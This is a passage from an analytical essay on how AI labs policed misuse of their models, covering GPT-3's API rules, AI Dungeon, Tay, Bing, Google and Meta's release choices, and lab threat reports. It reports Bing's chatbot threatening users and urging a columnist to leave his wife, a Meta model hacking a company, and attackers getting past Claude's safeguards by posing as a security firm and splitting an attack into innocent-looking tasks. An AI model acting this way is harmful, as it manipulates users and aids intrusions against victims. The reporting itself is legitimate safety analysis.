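Shevlane noticed that OpenAI listed more dangers as it gained more control over how its models were used. For GPT-2, it had mostly discussed fake text spreading online. For GPT-3, its guidelines covered articles written to rank well in search engines, the classification of tweets by political sentiment, and summaries of medically sensitive material. He suspects that labs pay most attention to risks they can do something about, though he acknowledges that GPT-3 was also more capable and that OpenAI had had more time to think.

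Cameron found it very difficult to write legal terms that separated acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. For example, OpenAI was fine with a researcher showing GPT-3 to a few friends, but did not want a researcher to put it on a screen at a public talk and ask it about Muhammad. Cameron also said that small companies shouldn't be making these decisions, but had to because there was no decent regulation. Shevlane answers the worry about concentrated power by arguing that a government could regulate one company that sees every use more easily than thousands of people with their own copies. That is probably true, but the company decides alone until a government does so.

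The API also didn't stop the ideas behind GPT-3 from spreading. GPT-3's success showed other labs that they could get much better models by using more computing power and data. Leahy thought that OpenAI did 99.9% of the damage when it published the paper.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, a text adventure from the Utah start-up Latitude, was one of OpenAI's prominent customers. Players type an action, and a language model writes what happens next. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, the game gained more than a million players in its first six weeks. It first ran on an older OpenAI model and later moved to GPT-3.

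In early 2021, some of the stories were found to contain sexual scenes with children. Accounts differ on who noticed. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team, wrote in DT Next's *Moral hazard* that he had discovered the problem. Latitude's history, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, says the company learned of stories that players had published and then approached OpenAI. By Latitude's account, OpenAI gave it a choice between building a filter very quickly and accepting OpenAI's own, which blocked sex and fantasy violence altogether. Latitude believed that OpenAI might otherwise shut it down.

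Latitude switched on a hastily built filter on 26 April without telling its players. The filter reacted to a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. It also stopped the story of a ballerina with a twisted ankle after the player swore. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one woman said her character could no longer hug her children goodbye before work. Players also found scenes that the filter should have caught but missed.

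The mistakes mattered more because Latitude's staff read flagged stories, including private ones, and might read the player's other stories too if a flag looked correct. A security researcher who had found a way into the game's data estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. One player, who had been using the game to work through her experience of childhood sexual abuse, told Vice it was as if someone had revealed "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

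Latitude also banned people automatically, some of them for sentences that AI Dungeon's model had written. This problem has no real equivalent on Facebook, where a post has an author. Players discovered that the text Latitude had used to adapt the model contained unsafe material. Latitude removed that material and trained a new version, then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe material.

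In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' stories and reached a new arrangement with OpenAI. If a request set off OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send it to one of its own models instead of blocking the player, as Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports. Players got slower responses but were wrongly flagged less often. The most doubtful requests no longer ran on OpenAI's servers or under its oversight. Some players had already turned to NovelAI, a rival built on an open model from EleutherAI, which attracted more than 6,000 people to its chat server within days of Latitude's announcement, before it had a product to test.

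Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said some moderation decisions were difficult "but not this one." He was right about the rule, but nobody in the dispute had a filter that could apply it accurately, and enforcing it by hand meant reading people's private writing. Robin, the OpenAI policy employee whom Shevlane interviewed, said the company had been ahead on monitoring political content but was somewhat surprised by this case.

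### Liam Porr's blog

In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, set out to show that GPT-3 could write posts that readers would think a person had written. He had no access to the API, so a doctoral student ran his requests and sent him the results. For each post Porr wrote a title, a short summary and the first couple of sentences, then chose the best of five to ten continuations and barely edited it. He did this about once a day for two weeks. One of the posts, on overthinking and productivity, reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. OpenAI had not noticed the experiment when Porr decided to end it.

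OpenAI's guidelines came to prohibit this kind of deception. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a developer named Harish asked what he had to disclose, and the reply quoted a rule against misleading users into thinking a person had written the text. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* also requires people who post the model's writing to label it in a way nobody could miss.

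No classifier could have detected the offence from Porr's text, because a self-help essay is harmless. Porr deceived readers by posting it without labelling it as AI-generated, on websites that OpenAI did not control. He told Shevlane that this would make moderation very hard for the company. Another interviewee thought it would be easy to pose as a researcher studying fake news and use the same account to mass-produce it.

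Social media platforms rely on evidence about accounts and audiences to find organised deception. Facebook's investigators, for example, can see which accounts post together and who is pretending to be whom. OpenAI had copied the platforms' screening of content but lacked this evidence, because it could see people writing the text but not what they did with it afterwards.

### What OpenAI found after two years

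In March 2022 OpenAI published a review of its experience since the launch. The company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had first aimed its rules and detection at dangers researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malware. It then found other kinds of misuse that it had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

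In a pilot study, OpenAI let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that its cap on output length had made little difference to how often people broke its policies. It came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be a greater risk than longer texts. OpenAI had drawn the wrong lesson from the Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016, whose posts were also short.

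In the review, OpenAI also admitted that it had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project, and so had filtered toxic material out of its training data less thoroughly than it might have. It said it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy. Existing academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing, so it was building its own tests and classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

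Political deception may have been more common than OpenAI's findings suggest. OpenAI gave no figures for each kind of misuse, and said only that it was looking for ways to share some. The kinds it named are also relatively easy to spot in the text, since an advertisement for a miracle cure has to mention the cure, but a propagandist who asks for an ordinary opinion piece looks like any other customer, as Porr did. The findings do show that OpenAI had prepared for too narrow a set of problems, and that it learned this only by letting people use the model.

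### From approval to enforcement afterwards

In March 2021 OpenAI still reviewed every application before launch. That November it let developers in supported countries sign up and experiment with the model without joining a waiting list, but they still needed approval to launch a product. From 25 October 2022 developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval before launching, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their products, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies*. OpenAI would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual checks. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, which let the public type almost anything and which reviewers in 2020 would have had trouble approving if a customer had proposed it.

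OpenAI began with stricter control than a social media platform's, closer to an app store's. By the end of 2022, it published general rules, let people in and acted on violations later, as social media platforms do. Tens of thousands of developers were using the API by then, and staff could hardly have reviewed a video from each.

Shevlane found that the guidelines of two other labs, Cohere in Canada and AI21 in Israel, closely resembled OpenAI's. In AI21's terms of use, the company's own name often linked to OpenAI's Charter, apparently by mistake. In June 2022 the three companies issued a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). It recommended that providers forbid uses such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, enforce their rules, document their models' weaknesses and publish what they learned about misuse. It also called for decent working conditions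 for the people who review outputs. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent supportive comments but did not commit to anything specific. Percy Liang of Stanford welcomed the effort but noted that it came from developers, and wanted more voices from universities, industry and civil society. The commitment was voluntary and loose. The statement listed approval before launch among the measures a provider might use, and less than five months later OpenAI stopped making developers wait for that approval.

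In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on uses and on content into a single policy, which it has revised several times since. GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* reports that OpenAI later decided to relax its ban on adult content and allow erotica for verified adults, a decision Adler thought might be premature.

The political ban was still in place in 2026. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits customers from using its tools to create or automatically send campaign emails, robocalls and social media posts, to build chatbots that talk to voters for a campaign, or to work out which voter should get which message. It also prohibits fake endorsements and other astroturfing. In 2020, OpenAI had recommended keeping a person in the loop to make risky products safer, but the 2026 rules forbid messages tailored to particular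 groups of voters even if a person checks each one before it goes out.

### Revenue and safety

In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the model was so large that few others could afford to run it, so an API would make it available to smaller businesses. Third, an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse.

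Cameron's account also suggests that the API began as an internal research tool rather than a safety measure. Researchers built the internal version around January 2020 so that more colleagues could experiment with large models, and people then realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron said that showing OpenAI could make money helped that relationship. Shevlane leaves open the possibility that the API was mainly a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

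OpenAI's motives are hard to tell apart from its choice of an API, since a company has to control access to a model both to charge for it and to police its use. The rules are better evidence, because they lost OpenAI money. It turned away political and adult businesses that would have paid, and it confronted a prominent customer over AI Dungeon, which later moved to another main supplier. However, a scandal about child abuse would have cost OpenAI more than these decisions did.

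In other cases, OpenAI put commercial interests ahead of caution. Its researchers had been so worried about speeding up the race towards AGI that they delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and deliberately made it dull, with few samples of the model's writing. Then the company began selling access to the model, early customers posted their best results online, and GPT-3 became one of the most talked-about AI systems. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list in 2021, it said better safeguards had made this possible, but the announcement gave no error rates outsiders could use to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

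## Google, Microsoft and Meta: caution, competition and open models

Google, Microsoft and Meta had far more to lose from a badly behaved model than OpenAI did. Each had a profitable business and huge numbers of users, and Google and Meta had spent years answering hostile questions from legislators. If the techlash taught companies to be careful with AI, the evidence should be easiest to find at these three. But a large company may hesitate because of public anger, employee protests or executives' fears for the existing business, and these pressures often occur together. One way to separate them is to look at what made a company stop hesitating.

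Some of the caution also predates the techlash. On 28 September 2016, six weeks before Trump's election, Amazon, Facebook, Google, its sister company DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, which Salesforce later consulted about CTRL. They wanted it to recommend good practice on issues such as safety, fairness and privacy, and gave outsiders seats on its board, but it had no power to stop a member from releasing a model. The founders cared about public trust in AI, but their concern can't have come from the scandals over Russian propaganda and Cambridge Analytica, which had not yet broken.

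### Microsoft, from Tay to Bing

Microsoft had already had its own scandal. On 23 March 2016 it launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to amuse Americans aged 18 to 24. Its developers had built it with public data and comedians' material, and had prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). Microsoft took it offline permanently after some of the tweets denied the Holocaust and others added to the harassment of women known for their work on video games.

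Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, who ran the research division, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had filtered, stress-tested and run user studies, but had still missed the weakness that a coordinated group of users exploited. He concluded that nobody could fully predict how people would misuse a system "without learning from mistakes", so developers had to improve it step by step with many people, often in public, while taking great care. OpenAI later made much the same argument for releasing its own models.

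Microsoft's later review process dealt with other dangers. The company set up an ethics committee in 2017 and an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Staff must report a project as a "sensitive use" if it could affect someone's access to things like credit or work, injure people physically or psychologically, or restrict human rights. Specialists then review it and may require changes. In 2019 Brad Smith, the company's president, said Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. He expected the system to make more mistakes with women and minorities. Giving up a sale is better evidence of caution than setting up a committee, but the worry about biased decisions owed little to social media.

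On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing. Google dominated search, and Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Within days the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, had threatened users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and he should leave his wife. This time Microsoft kept its chatbot online. On 17 February it limited conversations to five turns, because the model became unreliable in long ones, and four days later it began to relax the limit. In March it laid off the last members of a team that had helped product designers apply its AI principles, but kept its Office of Responsible AI. Platformer reported that an executive had earlier told the team that the company's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers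 fast.

Tay's tweets were probably more offensive than anything Bing wrote, but Tay was an experiment that earned no revenue, so Microsoft could shut it down without losing anything.

### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. The contract became public in March 2018, the same month as the Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel it, and around a dozen resigned. At the start of June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later Pichai published the company's AI Principles, which listed seven aims and ruled out four kinds of work: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything that breaks international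 law or human rights.

Employee protest was the immediate cause, but it drew some of its force from the public mood. The employees' letter argued that Google was already struggling to keep the public's trust and that Maven would damage its brand and its ability to recruit. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, had warned colleagues in a September 2017 email, later leaked to The New York Times, that any link to military AI would be "red meat to the media".

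Microsoft faced the same public mood as Google but refused to cancel a military contract. In February 2019 some of its employees demanded that it drop a $480 million deal to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected. The two cases are only partly comparable, because the Microsoft protest was far smaller than Google's and Microsoft had long sold to the military. Still, the contrast suggests that the backlash had little effect on such contracts unless a company's own engineers joined it.

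Employee pressure didn't always add a safeguard. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

### LaMDA and the reversal after ChatGPT

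Google presented LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It let the public try only a restricted version, in a test app that opened in August 2022. At a staff meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to Newsio (2022), which cites CNBC's reporting, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that the company had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt it more because people have to trust its answers. Entrepreneur quotes Dean as citing "reputational risk" and saying Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". A month later Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the same explanation for both companies' caution, saying they had a lot to lose by offering systems that make things up.

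The executives said outright that reputation was a reason for the delay. But they were also explaining to disappointed employees why a smaller company had beaten them, and caution was a more flattering explanation than slowness. More importantly, Dean wanted to protect Google's reputation for reliable search answers, and he could have made the same case without any backlash against Facebook.

Later events also suggest that Google's business mattered more than the backlash. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* reports that Morgan Stanley's lead analyst for Alphabet, Google's parent company, described a persistent fear that language models would take market share from Google and end its position as people's way into the internet. On 6 February 2023, about two months after the staff meeting, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, based on LaMDA. An advertisement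 showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March.

Politicians were no less hostile to technology companies in February than they had been in November, but Google's commercial incentives had changed. Its existing business had given it a reason to wait while no rival had a popular chatbot. Once ChatGPT had over a million users, Google had to weigh the threat that waiting posed to that business. ChatGPT may also have lowered the reputational risk by getting people used to chatbots that make mistakes.

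By 2024 Google was putting generated answers at the top of its search results, and some gave absurd advice, such as adding glue to pizza. Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that Liz Reid, the head of Search, told staff that Google would test extensively and respond quickly to problems but would not hold features back because of occasional ones. In 2022 Google's executives had said they were waiting because people trusted its answers, but less than two years later the company was willing to fix errors in search itself after launch.

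The pledge on weapons lasted only slightly longer. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, a sign of how little power protesters had by then. On 4 February 2025 it removed the whole list of work it would not do from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. In December 2022 Manyika had said that these technologies carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). The new principles still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This leaves Google to judge each military project individually, whereas the old list had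 ruled some out in advance. Five months after the change, the Pentagon awarded Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

### Galactica and the LLaMA leak

No company suffered more from the techlash than Facebook, yet for several years Meta was the one company of the three that gave its models away. A simple account of the techlash's influence would have predicted that Meta would become the most careful.

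On 15 November 2022 Meta published Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works, along with a website where anyone could try it. Users soon got it to write confidently worded nonsense, including a history of bears in space and an account of the benefits of eating crushed glass, and scientists complained about invented references. Meta took the website down after three days. LeCun, annoyed, asked the critics on Twitter whether they were happy now. Taking down the website removed the source of the embarrassing screenshots, but Meta left the model's weights, its trained parameters, available for download and could not recall copies people had downloaded.

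Meta was more selective with LLaMA, a family of language models it announced on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Like the Grover team in 2019, Meta had tried to get the benefits of openness while choosing who received the model, but a single recipient was enough to make the weights public.

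In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, criticising what they saw as a permissive release of LLaMA with little assessment of the risks. They noted that LLaMA would write a message in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 and let most businesses use it for free. Meta trained the chat version to refuse harmful requests and attached a usage policy, so the criticism may have had some effect. But its decision to give away a better model so soon after the letter suggests that avoiding another round of hearings was not its main concern.

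### Meta's case for open weights

Zuckerberg gave his reasons for supporting open models in a July 2024 essay. In passages collected in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*, he argued that open systems should be safer because many people can examine them. He thought a model's potential for harm should be judged by whether it helps someone more than a quick web search would. He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check.

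Zuckerberg also had commercial reasons for releasing Llama. He resented having had to build his services under Apple's rules for iPhone apps, so he didn't want to depend on a rival's AI. Releasing models would undercut the revenue of a company that sells access to them, but Meta earned its money from advertising. Releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", a remark recalled in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*.

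On the podcast Acquired in September 2024, Zuckerberg said that Facebook had made a political miscalculation by accepting blame for problems it had not caused, and called this a 20-year mistake. His comments are strong evidence that the backlash affected his thinking, but the lesson he took was that apologising hadn't worked, which gave him no reason to release models more cautiously.

In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg describes putting power in people's hands as the company's mission since its founding. He argues that the main danger is concentration of power. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to computer security, where defenders with good AI can find and fix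 flaws before attackers use them.

The argument depends on defence keeping up with attack when both sides have the same tools. That is plausible for software, which a company can often repair quickly, though many organisations are slow to install the repairs. It is much less plausible for a new pathogen, because a vaccine cannot be distributed like a software update. Zuckerberg asks for humility about biology because there are few precedents, but he also takes comfort from how rarely people have used their existing ability to make harmful compounds. That record is weak evidence of what would happen if AI gave the ability to far more people. The timing was also awkward, because he published the essay days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

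### Meta's release policy in 2026

Meta has retreated from openness in its AI models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) connected this with the risks Zuckerberg saw in superintelligence. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

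In August Meta changed course again. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, links the shift to Chinese competition and to Meta's wish to regain momentum after its models fell behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese developers led in open models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would have been better than the best Western one without Meta's new release and one from the start-up Reflection.

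Meta kept its promise on 15 October, when it released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Three days earlier it had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it offers only through its own products. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes the model as part of Meta's most capable series. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta now sells access to its models, which weakens the old argument that openness costs it no revenue. Wang's stated reasons or a wish to protect revenue could explain why Muse Wonder is closed, and Meta's behaviour so far doesn't show which does.

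Some caution survived in a different form. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. People had mainly blamed Facebook for other things. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

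Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model met the framework's thresholds and had extra safety training because its weights would be public. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and researchers have repeatedly removed safety training from open models this way. Meta published detailed test results with the model and said that a full evaluation report would follow soon. Releasing the model before the full report matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, because Meta can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded if the report reveals a problem.

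## Trust-and-safety teams and threat reports at AI labs

A lab that keeps a model on its own servers can investigate and ban people who abuse the model, which Meta can't do with anyone who has downloaded Muse Spark Open. Social media platforms had been investigating and banning abusive users for years. By 2024 some of the people who had done this work at Facebook had moved to OpenAI, which was publishing threat reports much like Facebook's.

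### From Facebook to OpenAI

Dave Willner was one of Facebook's original moderators and helped write its first content policies. He then built Airbnb's community policy team and was OpenAI's head of trust and safety from February 2022 to July 2023. In *Moderating AI and moderating with AI*, a talk at Harvard, Willner (2024) jokingly apologised for the state of content moderation, since he had been involved in it the entire time.

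He thinks people argue too much about the platforms' values and too little about how bad everyone is at sorting content. Facebook once had twelve full-time employees, with a year's experience of the work, independently classify child sexual abuse material. They agreed about 40% of the time. When the company first outsourced decisions on nudity to India, moderators there took down photos of people kissing and holding hands, because the rules told them to remove anything else that was sexually explicit. Classifiers reproduce these inconsistencies because companies train them to predict what a human moderator would decide.

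AI labs have the same problem when they steer a model with reinforcement learning, because they reward it for answers like those that a person or another model has classified as good. Willner said that the techniques for controlling models have "a lot of shared DNA" with content moderation, but he did not say that OpenAI hired him because of the backlash. OpenAI was already running classifiers on GPT-3 and cutting off customers before he arrived.

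Ben Nimmo, a specialist in influence operations, investigated them as an outside researcher, led Facebook's threat intelligence work from 2021, and joined OpenAI in early 2024. In 2020 he published the Breakout Scale, which rates an influence operation from 1 to 6 according to how far it spreads beyond its own accounts. An operation gets a 4 if mainstream media pick it up. OpenAI has used the scale in its threat reports since May 2024.

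The threat report is one of the clearest examples of the techlash's influence on AI labs. Facebook only began regularly publishing accounts of the propaganda networks it removed after the anger over the Russian accounts. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it was publishing its findings "as other tech companies do", and that years of detailed reporting by the platforms had helped make its investigations possible. This is good evidence that OpenAI copied the practice, but weaker evidence about its motive, because OpenAI's stated reason was to share information and it didn't mention wanting to avoid Facebook's treatment in the press and in Congress.

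Google had less need to recruit from other platforms because it had owned YouTube since 2006 and already had teams tracking hackers and propagandists. It extended those teams' work to its Gemini models. In January 2025 its threat intelligence group reported that state-backed users of Gemini were working faster but had not gained new abilities. Anthropic gave this work to a Safeguards team of policy writers, enforcement staff, investigators and engineers. That structure resembles a platform's trust-and-safety team, but also a bank's fraud department.

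### How an investigation works

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual process. Automated systems look for signs of abuse in what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and the hash matching that platforms use against terrorist videos. Hash matching can catch a known image when it is uploaded, but it does little against text a chatbot has just written, because there is no earlier copy to compare it with.

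Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversation, along with related ones, and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI also tries to ban the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. If reviewers see signs of serious harm outside the chat, a smaller group investigates and assesses the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

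Investigations of organised groups can start outside the lab, as in a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that began with a lead from Meta. OpenAI found a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles and Facebook posts on African politics and sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions in Russian. Investigators searched the open internet for the user's texts and found that many of the articles had appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. The university library's catalogue had no record of him, and his photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI banned the account, and Meta banned the Facebook Pages that had carried the posts.

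Meta could see where the Pages' managers were but not how they produced the articles. OpenAI could see the drafts and the manager's edits. This would have been harder for either company to put together alone.

OpenAI also shares technical indicators of the networks it finds with other companies so they can look for the same people. In May 2024, it said its own AI tools had cut its investigations from weeks or months to days.

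### What a lab can see

Before large language models, a platform's misinformation classifier might look at how fast and in what pattern people reshared a post, and barely at what the post said. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI team, explains that these behavioural signals were far more reliable than words, because people kept inventing new misspellings and codes. It is harder to hide that many accounts are promoting the same post.

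Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so there are no reshares or follower networks to analyse. A lab can still compare accounts. One group of users claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy, but OpenAI traced them to mainland China because they wrote in simplified Chinese characters and were mostly active during mainland business hours. When one person is chatting alone, the lab has little evidence besides the text, which may not show whether the user is a murderer or a novelist.

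However, a lab sees preparation that a platform never does. OpenAI found a scam operation, very probably in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. Its workers had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed a "kill" value for each victim, the amount the workers hoped to take in the final payment. Some workers identified themselves as scammers when asking for tax advice. In another campaign, a user in Pakistan pasted in instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day in defense of a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina. Others in the network asked for comments that would comply with Meta's guidelines.

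One user linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, forged documents, and people posing as US officials to frighten dissidents. The user had also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help.

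A lab usually cannot see what happens to text after a user copies it. OpenAI could not tell whether the supposed consultants had sent their emails, which offered US officials and analysts paid work. Liam Porr's GPT-3 blog exposed this weakness in 2020, and it remains, although investigators can now search the web for matching text. Users also move between models. The user behind the Godsin articles asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini, and the Chinese operation ran other models on its own computers.

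### What OpenAI reported, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 OpenAI described five influence operations it had stopped in three months. Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one from a commercial firm in Israel. They used OpenAI's models to write and translate articles and comments, invent biographies for fake accounts and fix code. Some operators carelessly published the model's refusal messages. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, meaning they had posted on several platforms without reaching real communities.

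By October 2024, OpenAI had counted more than 20 networks that year, according to *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), although this total included state-linked hackers as well as propagandists. A year later it counted more than 40 since February 2024. Both totals work out at about two a month, while the number of people using ChatGPT each week roughly quadrupled between August 2024 and October 2025. It seems more likely that the totals depend on how many investigations OpenAI can finish and decides to publish than that organised abuse stayed level as ChatGPT use grew.

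The 2025 reports gave more space to fraud. One scam network replied to golf posts on social media to attract American men in their forties who worked in medicine. Another sent text messages promising implausibly high pay for little work. OpenAI's investigators noticed that such scams tend to have three steps: making contact (the "ping"), stirring up an emotion (the "zing") and taking the money (the "sting"). Criminals followed the same steps by letter and telegraph in the nineteenth century, so AI mainly saves today's scammers labour, especially in translation.

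In February 2026 OpenAI presented seven cases and put two of the influence operations, the Godsin articles and the campaign in Argentina, at the low end of category 4. Both got this score, which looks like a large increase on 2024, because news websites had published some of their articles. Neither did well on social media. The Argentine campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. One Page in the African operation behind the Godsin articles had about 3,000 followers and three newer ones had almost none, but OpenAI found Godsin's byline on 53 articles online. OpenAI could not confirm how the Argentine campaign had got its articles accepted.

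OpenAI also looked at a batch of comments that it linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. Some got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The company concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI. If so, platforms can do more against such campaigns by removing popular fake accounts than labs can by banning the writers. (Whether AI-written arguments change votes is a separate question.)

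### Anthropic's reports on hacking

Anthropic's best-known cases involve cybercrime. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and extort money from them. The model helped break into networks, choose which files to take and write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

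In November 2025 Anthropic described a more ambitious campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. They targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the victims and the authorities.

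When a propagandist uses ChatGPT to write a comment and posts it elsewhere, the harm happens outside the lab's systems. When someone uses an AI agent for hacking, much of the crime passes through those systems as individual commands, so the lab can have better evidence of it than a social media platform has of almost any abuse. The lab also has to act faster, because the break-in may be under way while reviewers are still reading the evidence.

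Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published the November report without the technical indicators that other defenders needed to look for the same attackers or check its account. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because it was admitting that criminals and spies had got past its safeguards while also advertising that its model could do most of a spy's work.

### Counting abuse that nobody caught

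A threat report can show that a kind of abuse exists and how it works, but not how common it is, because the lab detects only some of the abuse and publishes only some of what it detects. Careless operators are probably overrepresented, since someone who tells a chatbot that he is a scammer is easier to catch than someone who doesn't. OpenAI also rates the impact of its own cases and has an interest in rating it low.

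Even the details of a case can be misleading. Notes by the Cambodian scammers suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI warned that it could not verify these claims, and scammers may well exaggerate when writing to their bosses.

Companies could estimate how many networks use ChatGPT the way biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If OpenAI found 20 such networks and Meta separately found 30, and 10 were on both lists, the best estimate of the total would be 20 × 30 ÷ 10, or 60. The two searches must be independent, so cases like Godsin's, which began with a tip from the other company, would not count. The estimate would also be too low if some operators were good at evading both companies. Outsiders would still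 learn more from a rough estimate than from another list of successes.

For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, along with 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. US law requires companies to report such material when they become aware of it. OpenAI also publishes content moderation reports in the European Union because the Digital Services Act requires them. The transparency page doesn't give the number of users OpenAI refers to the police over possible violence, which became important in 2026.

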